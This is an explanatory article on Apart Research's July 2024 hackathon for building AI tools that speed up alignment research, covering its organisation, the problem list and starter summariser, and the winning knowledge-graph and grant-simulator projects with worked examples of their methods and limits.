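# Apart Research's Research Augmentation Hackathon of July 2024: building AI tools for alignment research

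## How the hackathon was organised

The Research Augmentation Hackathon was a weekend event on 26–28 July 2024 at which small teams built software to help AI alignment researchers work faster, then submitted it for judging. Its full title was "Research Augmentation Hackathon: Supercharging AI Alignment". Apart Research organised it with help from local groups and from Jacques Thibodeau, an independent alignment researcher. Apart is a non-profit that runs weekend hackathons, which it also calls "sprints", on AI safety (the wider effort to prevent harm from AI systems). People could join online or in person, and prizes totalled $2,000.

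### Alignment research and how software might help

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people want without causing damage along the way, and to keep people able to supervise and correct them, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the British government's AI Security Institute. These methods also need to keep working as AI systems become more capable, which is difficult because a method that works on today's models may fail on later ones.

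Alignment researchers read papers and forum posts, write code, run experiments on AI models and apply for grants. Research augmentation means using software to make them more productive at these tasks. At the July hackathon, this software was mostly language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can summarise, answer questions and write code.

Tools of this kind are limited by how much text a language model can process at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. If the window is 4,000 tokens and a researcher wants a summary of a 12,000-token paper, the software has to cut the paper into pieces that fit, a step programmers call chunking. It usually needs more than three pieces, because the instructions and the summary also take up room in the window. The model summarises each piece, the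 software joins the summaries, and if the result is still too long, the model summarises it again. One of the summarisers in Apart Research's *Research Augmentation Hackbook*, the starter code and guide for this event, works this way. The drawback is that if a claim is on page 2 and its caveat is on page 20, the model may never process them together.

Finding related papers calls for a different technique. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a text, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. A program can therefore match two papers whose authors use different words for the same idea. A common way to compare two lists, *a* and *b*, is to treat them as arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them:

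cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is close to 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when they are at right angles, which usually means the texts have little to do with each other.

### Apart Research and the route from a weekend to a paper

In a funding request for the first half of 2024, Apart Research reported running 19 sprints since November 2022, with 1,248 participants and 209 submitted projects. Esben Kran was its director and Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier its co-director. Apart relied on local organisers for the in-person sites, and had by then offered sprints at more than 50 locations, including Stanford, Oxford and places in India, Vietnam, Brazil and Kenya. Around January 2026, it reported totals of more than 6,000 participants and 55 events.

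According to Apart Research's *Apart Sprints*, people take part on Discord, a chat and voice platform, or at a local site. Mentors answer questions live, the organisers provide starter code and ideas, and latecomers can join halfway through.

A weekend is only long enough for a pilot experiment or a prototype. Apart uses its hackathons partly as a filter. Someone with a job in engineering or physics can try safety research for two days without leaving that job, and Apart sees what they can produce before committing substantial support. In July 2024 the next step for a promising team was the Apart Lab Fellowship, an online programme of three to six months in which participants turned a project into an academic paper with help from mentors and project managers. In late 2024 Apart added an intermediate stage, the Apart Lab Studio, which it later said was meant to make the whole pipeline more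 efficient. The first-placed team from the July hackathon entered the Studio in January 2025.

The Studio first gives an invited team about two weeks to turn its weekend submission into a polished blog post, according to Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application*. Apart's staff want less jargon, a comparison with the closest earlier work, perhaps more samples or an analysis of uncertainty, and a frank account of limitations. They warn against improving the method at this stage, because teams that try are likely to take on more than they can finish. Teams that continue spend about four weeks on a research proposal, which can also form part of a grant application, according to Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*. Apart may invite the teams with the most suitable proposals to the Fellowship.

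Apart Research's *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, a later description of the programmes, reports that Apart usually invites the top 5–20% of hackathon projects to the Studio, and that about 40% of Studio participants go on to the Fellowship. Together these figures imply that roughly 2–8% complete the whole route, a rough estimate because the first figure counts projects and the second counts people. The full route takes four to eight months at a minimum of ten hours a week, by default without a stipend. Apart considers narrowing the pool this way a good use of limited staff time.

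All of this suits research papers better than software, so it was an awkward fit for the July teams, whose task was to build tools. A team that has built a tool needs users, bug fixes and somebody to pay the running costs. The Studio accepts a polished "artifact" in place of a blog post, but its second stage ends in a research proposal, and Apart describes the Fellowship's product as a conference or workshop paper.

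### Thibodeau's part, and the five- to tenfold aim

Jacques Thibodeau announced the hackathon on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, two days before the event began. He told readers that they needed no advanced knowledge of AI to take part and pointed them to the Hackbook to find a project. He also wrote a list of problems for the teams to start from.

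Thibodeau's research covered evaluations (tests of what a model can or will do), interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems that may come to outperform them). But by the summer of 2024, much of Thibodeau's attention was on tools. About two years earlier, Thibodeau had helped build the Alignment Research Dataset, a public collection of alignment papers and posts. By Thibodeau's account, someone on OpenAI's alignment team had used it, and it supplied the material for Stampy.ai, a website that answers questions about AI safety.

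The newer project was an "Alignment Research Assistant", a set of language-model tools that would work together inside a researcher's code editor. On 18 June 2024, about five weeks before the hackathon, Thibodeau asked for people to help build it in a post in *jacquesthibs's Quick takes*. Thibodeau planned to find out within two or three months whether other researchers found it useful. The hackathon fell within that period, and Thibodeau called it "very much related" to the assistant. The assistant was to stay private for the time being, whereas the Hackbook called for hackathon teams to build open-source tools, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

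The event's London organisers, EA Tech London and Safe AI London, wrote in *Supercharging Alignment Hackathon* that they aimed to raise productivity in AI safety research "by 5x or even 10x". They did not explain how to measure this, what the starting point was, or whether the gain was meant to come from one tool or many combined.

The five- to tenfold gain was modest compared with Thibodeau's earlier plans. His grant proposal for the assistant set a goal of raising alignment productivity 10 to 100 times in the last year before the arrival of dangerous artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at a human level or above. The Hackbook also aimed to boost productivity but gave no figure. So the five- to tenfold gain is best read as an ambition, and probably as a way to attract participants. None of the organisers presented it as a forecast of what two days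 of programming would achieve.

### The weekend in London

The London site has the fullest public description. Two local groups, EA (effective altruism) Tech London and Safe AI London, ran it at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA). Fox, Brozowski and colleagues described LISA in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* as a research centre for individual researchers and small organisations, open since September 2023. LISA is a charity, and its main project is a shared office that also hosts events. Residents have included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Participants therefore spent the weekend in a building that alignment researchers use every day, although the organisers did not say whether any of the residents would be there.

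EA Tech London and Safe AI London gave this timetable:

- Monday 22 July, 3pm: a preparatory workshop online, through Apart's Discord server
- Friday 26 July, 5pm to 10pm: a keynote talk, streamed live to the venue, then time to meet people, form teams and collect ideas
- Saturday 27 July, 10am to 10pm: building, with dinner from Safe AI London
- Sunday 28 July, 10am to 10pm: more building, dinner again, and a "show and tell" at night

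Participants had at most 24 hours at the venue across the two building days, including meals and presentations. They could come alone, bring a team or ask the organisers to match them with one, and they didn't have to stay for the whole weekend.

The organisers encouraged everyone to finish with a full working demo and a blog post "or similar", and warned that this would take a lot of time even for a team. That meant getting a tool working by Sunday night and explaining it clearly enough for a stranger to understand and judge it. The write-up could also help participants get into Apart's follow-up programmes, which select people based on what they submit.

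The London organisers asked for prototypes of AI-powered research tools, "primarily as VS Code extensions". VS Code is a free code editor from Microsoft, and extensions add new functions to it. Many people who run experiments on AI models spend much of their day in an editor like this. Thibodeau had explained in notes on the assistant that a tool inside the editor lets researchers keep working without switching to a browser. Extensions were evidently not required, because a website won first prize, with a VS Code extension in second place.

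The London organisers also promised "real research challenges" from AI alignment organisations. They did not name the organisations, and Thibodeau both wrote and posted the problem list.

### Judging and turnout

Much less is known about how the competition ran. Neither Thibodeau nor the London organisers named the keynote speaker or the judges. They also did not give the judging criteria, say how the $2,000 would be divided between places, or list any other in-person sites. They mentioned no formal tracks, whereas Apart announced five for a January 2026 hackathon on AI governance that also had $2,000 in prizes.

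Apart Research's other events suggest how this one may have been run. For a hackathon earlier in 2024 on the risks of AI to society, it set the deadline at 7pm Pacific time on Sunday, early Monday morning in Europe. Reviewers started judging straight afterwards, and the award ceremony followed on Wednesday. At Apart's sprint on AI and democracy, a jury chose the winners. The reviewers' comments in Apart Research's *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint* covered, among other things, how many scenarios a team had considered, how solid the technical work was and how clearly the team had written it up.

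Two details from the July winners are compatible with a similar timetable. The GitHub repository *grant-application-simulator* (mtrazzi, 2024) dates the first release of the second-placed project to Monday 29 July. The first-placed team dated its win to August in the code repository for its *AI Alignment Research Graph*. The judges therefore seem to have taken at least a few days. The first-placed team's repository also displays the logos of LISA and Safe AI London, so the team probably worked from the London site.

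It is not known how many people took part in July or how many projects they submitted. A month earlier, Apart Research had counted 189 participants and 21 final entries at a hackathon on detecting deception by AI models, which it ran with Apollo Research. That is nine people per entry, but the eight teams that Apart singled out had only two to five members each. If the other teams were of similar size, more than 80 participants never submitted anything. A sign-up figure for July would therefore be a poor guide to how many submitted projects the two prize winners competed against.

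## The problems set and the starter code

Each team first had to decide which part of a researcher's work to speed up. Thibodeau posted seven problem statements in *jacquesthibs's Quick takes* on 15 July, eleven days before the hackathon. Each statement describes a difficulty and asks how a tool might ease it, but leaves the design to the team. The list was most useful to newcomers, since someone who has never done alignment research has little idea what slows it down.

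### Reading papers and connecting ideas

Reading a paper takes a long time and often turns out not to be worth it. Thibodeau thought researchers therefore read too many papers or almost none, and that those who read few miss useful details. He wanted an assistant that goes through new and old papers unprompted and passes on only what a particular researcher would value. A weekend version could use embeddings. The researcher writes down a few open questions, the program compares them with each new abstract, and a language model explains why the closest matches might matter. The cut-off is hard to set, because a loose one leaves the researcher with another pile of reading, while a strict one drops the paper from a neighbouring subject that might have helped most.

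Another problem was how to connect all the ideas in the field. Thibodeau wanted to bring together open questions, projects and criticisms of them, so that researchers could find well-grounded directions faster. He thought this might later help guide AI agents too. A small team could link papers by topic and let people browse the links, as the first-place team did with its AI Alignment Knowledge Graph. Linking a claim to the best objection to it is harder, because two papers on the same subject tend to get similar embeddings whether or not they agree. A language model or a person still has to work out how they relate.

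### Running experiments

Alignment researchers often get a first result within a day by working in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its output. Turning that result into a full study takes much longer, because they have to repeat the experiment with other models, datasets and interventions. Four models, five datasets and three interventions make 60 combinations. A tool built in a weekend could convert the notebook into a program that runs every combination, records the results and restarts any run that crashes.

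Running everything is not always sensible, though, and a separate statement asks how researchers can get "the most bits of information in the shortest time". A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the probability of "yes" is *p*, the expected information is:

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Suppose a researcher is 99% sure that an experiment will work. Running it yields about 0.08 bits of information on average, against 1 bit for an experiment with even odds. But if the first experiment takes one hour and the second takes 20, the first yields more per hour (0.08 bits against 0.05). A simple tool could take a probability and a time estimate for each planned experiment and rank them by information per hour. The ranking would be only as good as those guesses, and it wouldn't reflect whether the questions were worth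 answering.

Thibodeau also thought many alignment researchers used language models less than they wanted to. Some didn't know how to write good prompts or found it took too long. The models often lacked context about the project or knowledge of the latest techniques. A team could address much of this with a set of tested prompts and a program that automatically adds the project's notes and relevant papers to them. *LLMs for Alignment Research*, an essay on making these models more useful to safety researchers, likewise suggests better prompting, along with training models specifically for the work. It also calls for a systematic study of what the models can and cannot help with, which a team could start in a weekend by trying one model on 20 real research tasks.

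The most ambitious problem statement is about how AI agents might automate parts of alignment research. An agent is a model that can use other programs and choose its next step based on the results. Thibodeau's example was MAIA, which Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues built to work out what individual units in image-processing models respond to (*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, 2024). MAIA runs on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text. It often begins by finding the 15 images that activate a unit most strongly. It then writes short programs that generate or edit images to test a hypothesis, for example by putting a bow tie first on a pet and then on a child.

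Rott Shaham and colleagues tried MAIA on 100 units from each of three vision models. Its descriptions predicted the units' behaviour better than those from an earlier method that ran no experiments, and often about as well as those by human experts. People still had to steer it away from confirmation bias and conclusions based on small samples. A weekend team would have needed a much narrower project, such as an agent that reruns one experiment with different random seeds and reports whether the result holds.

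Researchers have since taken the idea further. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes agents that extract features from a language model and explain them, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether language models can help align themselves.

### Why the objective matters more than speed

The remaining statement is about choosing what to work on. Thibodeau argued that making researchers highly efficient "means nothing if they are not working on the right things". He estimated that choosing projects and next steps well can make a difference of anywhere from zero to more than a hundredfold.

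A formula from Spencer Greenberg, the founder of the website ClearerThinking.org, makes the argument easier to see. Greenberg (2016), in *10 productivity tips from ClearerThinking founder Spencer Greenberg*, defined the total value of someone's work as:

total value = hours × output per hour × value of output

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, and each experiment takes 20 hours and is worth 3 units. The week's total is 6 units. A tool that makes the researcher five times faster would raise the total to 30, and so would choosing experiments worth five times as much. If the experiments are worth nothing, the total is zero at any speed.

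The weakness of this argument is that speed and the choice of objective affect each other. A researcher who can test an idea in two days instead of two weeks finds out sooner if it doesn't work, and can move on. Even a failed experiment may be useful if it saves others from trying it. Thibodeau's argument therefore applies most clearly to people who keep working quickly on the wrong project. He worried about this too, and in his statement on iteration speed he warns against being "tunnel-visioned on the wrong project for months/years".

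A tool for choosing objectives would also be hard to judge. In a weekend, a team could build one that prompts the researcher to name a result that would make them drop the project, lists earlier attempts and criticises the plan. But it might take months or years to learn whether the advice was good, whereas anyone watching a demo can see whether a paper summariser works. This gave teams a reason to choose problems with visible results, even if Thibodeau was right that objectives matter more.

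### Why the organisers favoured VS Code

EA Tech London and Safe AI London favoured building the tool as a VS Code extension but did not explain why. The likely reason is that Thibodeau was building his Alignment Research Assistant around the same editor. On 5 July he had published a list of tasks for anyone who wanted to contribute to the assistant.

The first task was to adapt Continue, an existing extension that connects language models to the editor. Building on it would have suited a hackathon team, because the team would not have had to write its own chat window. An editor extension can also use the files the researcher has open, so the model is less likely to lack context.

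Several of the other tasks in Thibodeau's list were small enough for a weekend prototype:

- **A simulated paper reviewer:** a language model that criticises a draft as an academic reviewer would. Thibodeau suggested training or prompting it with data from OpenReview, a website that publishes reviews of conference papers.
- **A jargon explainer:** a sidebar that picks out the important technical terms in a text and explains them, along with what the reader needs to know first.
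- **An assistant that volunteers suggestions:** a language model that periodically looks through the researcher's project and comments in a side chat. Thibodeau warned that too many comments would break the researcher's concentration, and proposed an option to hold them until the end of a work session.

Thibodeau tried to put a web browser inside the editor, but he could not log in to the website for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. An editor also doesn't suit some of the work. Researchers who mainly write theory may rarely open one, and a map of hundreds of papers needs more room than a sidebar has. Thibodeau's list included some tools outside VS Code, such as a personalised research newsletter and a Discord bot that would suggest papers relevant to a project proposal.

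### The Hackbook's paper summariser

Teams could start from the Hackbook, which contained a basic paper summariser with a web interface. Apart Research wrote separate exercises for researchers, on improving the summaries, and for engineers, on making the program faster and more reliable. The engineering exercises included storing finished summaries for reuse and handling long jobs in the background.

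On the Saturday of the hackathon, Yonatan Cale commented under Thibodeau's announcement that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could probably do these engineering exercises with one prompt each. Thibodeau saw the comment in October and agreed that language models should be able to solve some of them quickly. If so, the exercises were a poor use of a team's limited time, and choosing the right problem mattered more than being able to write standard code.

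The Hackbook's default summariser uses Facebook's *bart-large-cnn*, a version of BART, which was trained to restore deliberately corrupted text. This version has about 406 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was further trained to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles. It can process at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than a typical research paper contains.

The following example is illustrative, because the Hackbook's guide does not give a chunk size or a summary length. Suppose the paper is 10,000 tokens long:

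1. The program splits the paper into ten pieces of 1,000 tokens.
2. BART summarises each piece separately, in about 130 tokens.
3. The program joins the ten summaries, which gives 1,300 tokens.
4. This is still over the limit, so the program splits the text in two and BART summarises both parts, which leaves about 260 tokens.

Suppose the second piece of the paper reports that a monitoring system caught 95% of deceptive answers, and the ninth reports that it caught only 40% when the researchers tried a larger model. BART summarises the 95% figure without access to the caveat. When it reaches the ninth piece, it may drop the 40% figure as a detail, or keep it without identifying the system. The second pass doesn't fix this, because about seven and a half summaries fit into the first part, so the claim and the caveat are again in different parts. The final summary may give only the 95% figure.

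Later research confirms that this method has an accuracy problem. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, found that repeated merging can amplify a model's false statements. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) explains that each round of rewriting is another chance to invent or lose information. For example, if a caveat has an 80% chance of surviving each pass, it has only a 64% chance of surviving two.

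One remedy is to carry some of the original text forward. Ou and Lapata tested this on 151 sets of court documents and 194 books, each longer than 100,000 tokens. The version that scored best most often selected important sentences from the source and gave them to the model alongside the summaries at each merge. A hackathon team could have added a simple form of this to the Hackbook, for instance by always keeping sentences from the paper's limitations section.

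The Hackbook's other option was Llama 2, a more powerful language model from Meta. Apart Research chose the version with 7 billion parameters and stored each one in 8 bits to save memory. That still takes about 7 gigabytes, compared with about 1.6 for BART at its usual 32 bits. Apart therefore left the Llama 2 code "commented out", so that it wouldn't run unless the user enabled it and people with less powerful computers could run the rest. Llama 2 has a context window of about 4,000 tokens, so the 10,000-token paper would still have to be split, but into fewer pieces. Llama 2's main advantage is that it follows written instructions. A team could ask it to list every claim with its limitations, whereas *bart-large-cnn* only produces a summary.

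### Checking the summaries

Apart left the evaluation code for the teams to write and suggested a measure called ROUGE. It compares a summary with a reference summary written by a person and counts the words or phrases they share. The most common version, ROUGE-n, looks at runs of *n* words. Precision (*P*) is the share of the runs in the computer's summary that also appear in the reference, and recall (*R*) is the share of the runs in the reference that also appear in the computer's summary. The score combines them:

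F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the reference is "the monitor caught most deceptive answers in small models" and a summary has "large" in place of "small", eight of the nine words match, so the summary's ROUGE-1 score is 0.89 even though the finding is wrong. The sentence "detection usually worked on smaller networks" is close in meaning to the reference but shares no words with it, so it scores zero. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) warns that high word overlap can hide small factual errors like the one in the first summary, and *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) cautions that ROUGE cannot measure factual accuracy properly.

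ROUGE is also unreliable for comparing systems of similar quality. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) found that ROUGE's correlation with human judgement was near zero when the systems' scores were as close as they often are in practice. A hackathon team comparing two prompts or two ways of splitting a paper would probably get scores this close. It might have learned more by listing 50 important caveats from real papers and counting how many the summaries kept.

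A team starting today could usually skip splitting papers. Ou and Lapata give context windows of 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 and up to 2 million for Google's Gemini, so a 10,000-token paper fits whole. The team could spend its weekend checking summaries or comparing many papers at once.

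## The winning projects and what became of them

The AI Alignment Knowledge Graph, a website that maps alignment papers by topic, won first place. The Grant Application Simulator, a VS Code extension that predicts how particular funders would react to a proposal, came second. Both ran on Anthropic's language models, which were newer than the models in the Hackbook's summariser. It is not known which project came third, what the other teams submitted or why the judges ranked the top two in this order.

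### How the Knowledge Graph worked

The team took the arXiv papers from the Alignment Research Dataset. arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, often before journal review. An Anthropic model sorted the papers into topics and subtopics, and the team's program saved the result as a folder of Markdown files, which are plain text with simple marks for headings and links. Quartz, a free program that turns such folders into websites, published the files and drew a map of the links between them, according to *AI Alignment Research Graph*.

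Quartz draws a dot for each file and a line for each link between files. If a file on ways of supervising AI systems links to one on debates between models, the two appear as connected dots. The line probably means only that the model placed one subject under the other. Thibodeau had also wanted to connect ideas with criticisms of them, which the line doesn't do.

Visitors to *AI Alignment Research Graph* could click on a dot to read a summary of the topic, search for papers by title, author or abstract, or start from a list of main topics at the bottom. The team meant the graph for both newcomers and experienced researchers, but newcomers probably had more to gain. Someone coming from physics may not know that a subject exists, whereas a specialist already knows the main papers in their own area and would mostly use the map to look at neighbouring areas.

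The design made the site cheap to keep online. The team ran all the language model processing before anyone visited, so the model fees were the same for ten visitors as for ten thousand. But the map goes out of date. To add new papers, someone has to get a newer copy of the dataset, pay for the model again and rebuild the site.

The team also left some work unfinished. Its to-do list includes running the grouping program "on the entire source", so the weekend map evidently covered only part of the material. In another note, the team suggests adding sources other than arXiv. This would have made a big difference, because the dataset also contains forum posts, where alignment researchers often publish ideas and objections that they never write up as papers.

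A later project ran a similar process on more than 3,000 AI safety papers from arXiv. *Research Taxonomy Generator and Visualizer* describes a tool that uses language models to arrange the papers into a hierarchy of topics, which people can browse as a map.

### Apart Lab Studio and the second version

The Knowledge Graph team was among the first to join the Studio, in January 2025. By November 2025, Apart Research had supported 45 people from its hackathons in the Studio. Apart expected teams to direct their own projects. According to Apart, teams could book feedback sessions with its staff in a Discord voice channel, and they filled in a short progress form each week. A later description, Apart Research's *Fellowships*, also mentions credits for commercial AI models. Such credits would have helped the Knowledge Graph team, which still had to run a paid model over most of its source material.

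It is not known what the team wrote in the Studio or whether it went on to the Fellowship. But work on the map continued, and the GitHub organisation that hosts the winning project, ai-safety-graph, later published a second system. Its list of example papers runs to August 2025, so somebody was still working on it at least seven months after the team joined the Studio. It is unclear whether the Studio's support contributed to this work.

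The second system works in seven steps, according to ai-safety-graph's *AI Safety Pipeline & Visualisation*:

1. Download the records of papers from arXiv's computer science, statistics and economics sections.
2. Keep the papers that match certain keywords.
3. Compute an embedding for each of these papers with SPECTER2, a language model trained on scientific text.
4. Keep the papers whose embeddings are close to the average of some chosen example papers, called seeds.
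5. Sort the remaining papers into clusters.
6. Give each cluster a label.
7. Export the map and the paper summaries as data files for a website.

In the weekend version, a language model grouped the papers. The second version does this with embeddings and standard statistical methods, and its setup instructions no longer include an Anthropic key. The embedding model, SPECTER2, is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so processing thousands of papers costs very little. This makes the main item on the old to-do list unnecessary. The new system doesn't cover forum posts, because it takes papers directly from arXiv and no longer uses the Alignment Research Dataset.

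### How the seed filter works

SPECTER2 turns a paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, according to IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics that made a similar map of its own research. The filter averages the seed papers' lists, number by number, and scores every other paper by how close its list is to that average. It drops papers that score below a threshold, which is 0.92 in the example command.

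ai-safety-graph does not name the measure of closeness in its guide. The example below assumes cosine similarity, the usual choice with SPECTER2, and uses lists of two numbers instead of 768.

Suppose seed A is (1, 0) and seed B is (0.8, 0.6). Their average is (0.9, 0.3), which has a length of about 0.949. Paper D is at (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1, so its score is:

(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.949) = 0.78 / 0.949 ≈ 0.82

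The filter drops paper D. Paper C, at (0.9, 0.436), scores about 0.99 and stays.

Paper D's cosine similarity to seed B alone is 0.96, well above the threshold. The filter rejects it anyway, because seed A pulls the average away from it. The obvious remedy is to make paper D a seed too. The average then moves to about (0.8, 0.467), and the scores change as follows:

| Paper | Embedding | Score with seeds A and B | Score with D as a third seed |
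|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | (1, 0) | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Seed B | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.949 | 0.993 |
| Paper C | (0.9, 0.436) | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| Paper D | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.822 | 0.921 |

Paper D now just passes, but seed A falls below 0.92 and would fail the filter, even though it is part of the average. This happens because AI safety is too broad for a single average to represent well. Comparing each paper with its nearest seed might work better. Paper D would then pass from the start, with 0.96, and seed A would always pass because it would match itself. But one badly chosen seed would let in every paper close to it.

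The threshold also needs careful setting, because SPECTER2 tends to give high scores to almost any pair of scientific papers. Dhakal, Paudel and Sigdel (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Driven Semantic Similarity-Based Pipeline for Rapid Literature Review*, compared one paper with 178 candidates. The SPECTER2 scores all fell between 0.756 and 0.945, while those from a general-purpose embedding model ranged from 0.070 to 0.804. With SPECTER2, a cut-off of 0.924 kept only 11 papers. Nobody had labelled the candidates as relevant or irrelevant, so it is unclear whether those were the right 11.

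These figures don't show how strict 0.92 is in the alignment map, because scores against an average are usually higher than scores against a single paper. Averaging cancels out some of what is peculiar to each seed. But the figures suggest that moving the threshold by 0.02 could add or remove a large share of the papers, so anyone using the filter should try several values. *Weakly Supervised Adaptation of Scientific Embeddings for Exploratory Literature Mapping* (2026) links two papers in its map if their cosine similarity is above 0.94, and the researchers checked how the map changed at other thresholds. They also trained SPECTER2 further on papers from a single field, using shared references as a sign that two papers are related. That might help an alignment map, where papers differ from each other much less than they differ from chemistry papers.

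### How the choice of seeds can hide new work

The seeds that ai-safety-graph supplies date from August 2024 to August 2025, so they reflect what the team regarded as AI safety research in that year. Suppose that in 2026 some economists start studying how large groups of AI agents might collude in markets, and their papers use the vocabulary of auctions and pricing. The keyword filter may remove these papers before SPECTER2 processes them, and any that get through may be too far from the average of the seeds.

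A reader using the map to choose a research direction would see an empty space, might conclude that nobody was working on the subject, and could then spend months repeating existing work. Dhakal and colleagues warn that their own system's threshold may also exclude important papers that use different wording. A simple check would be to read 50 randomly chosen rejected papers every month and see whether any belong on the map.

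The clustering step can also hide new work. The example command runs three methods. K-means and agglomerative clustering divide the papers into a number of groups that the user chooses, here eight. If the field has twelve distinct subjects, some have to share a group. The third method, HDBSCAN, groups papers in dense areas and leaves stray papers ungrouped. Its minimum cluster size in the example is five, so a new subject with four papers can't have its own cluster.

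The labels come partly from TF–IDF, a way of finding words that are common in one group and rare in the others. In its simplest form, a word's score in a cluster is:

score = frequency in the cluster × log(*N* / *n*)

Here *N* is the number of clusters and *n* is the number that contain the word. With eight clusters, a word like "model" that appears in all of them scores zero, because log(8/8) = 0. A word that appears in only one cluster has its frequency multiplied by log 8, or about 2.1. This gives distinctive labels, but a cluster that combines two subjects may get a label that describes only the larger one.

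The example command in the instructions downloads papers from January to December 2024, but more than half of the period covered by the seeds falls in 2025. Anyone who copies the commands exactly will not have the 2025 seeds in their database. ai-safety-graph does include a separate note warning users to download papers from the same period as the seeds.

*The Guardrail*, a later website that tracks AI safety research, uses no seeds. Instead, a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, checks new arXiv papers every day against a written description of AI safety. This method can accept a paper on market collusion even if no earlier paper resembles it, but the results depend on the description and on how well the model applies it. The site's developer says the model makes mistakes but catches most relevant papers.

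### The Grant Application Simulator

The simulator is closely related to the simulated paper reviewer on Thibodeau's task list for the Alignment Research Assistant, although none of his seven problem statements was about funding. The user opens a grant proposal in VS Code, selects the text and clicks one of three buttons. The first produces feedback in the style of four people who have assessed AI safety grant proposals: Evan Hubinger, Adam Gleave, Oliver Habryka and Austin Chen. A summary precedes the full comments. The second produces criticism of the research methods in the style of the alignment researchers Ethan Perez, Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano. The third simulates a debate between two of the grantmakers.

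The predictions are based on a small folder of text files, one for each person. For the grantmakers, mtrazzi collected comments from Manifund, a website where people publicly ask for funding, and write-ups from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from AI and other threats to humanity's future. The researchers' files contain less material. Shah's and Christiano's each have one post, and Perez's has one post and Claude's summary of another. The extension evidently gives the relevant file and the proposal to an Anthropic model, which writes what that person might say. Users can add someone else by supplying a file and changing a line of code.

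mtrazzi included a disclaimer that the results are predictions from limited data and do not represent these people's views. This is an important warning, because a fluent paragraph under a real person's name is easy to mistake for that person's opinion.

### What a simulated verdict can tell an applicant

The simulator is most useful for finding objections that a funder has often made in public. If Habryka has repeatedly asked in his write-ups how a project would reduce risk, the simulator's feedback on a proposal that never explains this is likely to include the same question, and the applicant can fix the gap before a real funder reads it. The feedback is also private and takes seconds, whereas real grantmakers are busy and often reject applications without giving detailed reasons.

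A prediction about whether the funder would pay is much less useful. Real decisions depend on the budget, the other applications that month, references and what the funder knows about the applicant, none of which is in the text files. Public write-ups also tend to explain grants that a fund made, so the model may be given many reasons to approve an application and few to reject one.

A made-up example shows how little a favourable verdict might mean. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals and accepts 20. The simulator approves 16 of those 20, but also 40 of the 80 that the funder rejects. Of the 56 proposals the simulator approves, the funder accepts 16, or 29%. That is higher than the 20% for all proposals, but an applicant with a favourable verdict will still probably be rejected. An unfavourable verdict would be somewhat more informative, since the funder accepts only 4 of the other 44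 proposals, or 9%.

mtrazzi did not publish a comparison with real decisions. One way to make it would be to take old proposals with known outcomes, remove any comments about them from the text files and count how often the simulator agreed with the funder. The model might still remember some famous cases from its training, so recent proposals would be best.

Another limitation of the debate feature is that the same model writes both simulated grantmakers' arguments, so an error in its interpretation of the proposal will probably appear in both. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who read the proposal separately.

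Widespread use could also make applications less informative for funders. If every applicant revises a proposal until it passes the simulated Habryka's review, Habryka will receive proposals that all answer his usual questions well, even from applicants who have not thought much about those questions.

### Why the simulator became harder to use

During the hackathon, mtrazzi had plenty of Anthropic credit and did not hit the company's per-minute limits on requests and tokens. In an update on 22 October 2024, mtrazzi warned that some features broke for people without a high-level Anthropic account.

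One click can exceed a user's rate limit because it can set off several large requests. If a proposal is 3,000 tokens long and each grantmaker's file is 10,000, feedback from four people requires the model to read 52,000 tokens. With a limit of 40,000 tokens a minute, the fourth request fails, while feedback from one person needs only 13,000 tokens and goes through. mtrazzi suggested fixing this by cutting each list to one person. Users could then no longer have compared several reactions, and presumably the debate would have gone too, since it needs two people.

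The simulator also took more than ten seconds to answer, and its answers sometimes broke off in the middle. Even someone who only wanted comments on a grant proposal had to download the code, compile it and start it in VS Code's debugging mode.

mtrazzi last changed the code on 23 October 2024 and did not mention joining the Studio. By March 2025, no one had starred the repository (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) or made a public copy to develop further. Some people may still have used it, since anyone can download the code without leaving a visible trace.

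## Whether such tools speed up alignment research

Checking the London organisers' aim of a five- to tenfold gain would first require deciding what to measure. The time taken by a single step, such as reading a paper, is easiest to measure. A researcher's monthly output is a broader measure. Progress on the research question matters most but is hardest to measure.

### Why a faster step is not faster research

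Suppose reading takes 20% of a researcher's time and a summariser makes it ten times faster. Reading now takes 2% of the former total and everything else still takes 80%, so the whole job takes 82% of the time it used to. That is a gain of about 1.2 times. If a tool makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, then:

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

A reading aid alone could not have met the organisers' aim, because even instant reading would make the work as a whole only 1.25 times as fast. A tool that makes tasks ten times faster would have to cover 89% of the work to give a fivefold gain overall, and all of it to give a tenfold gain.

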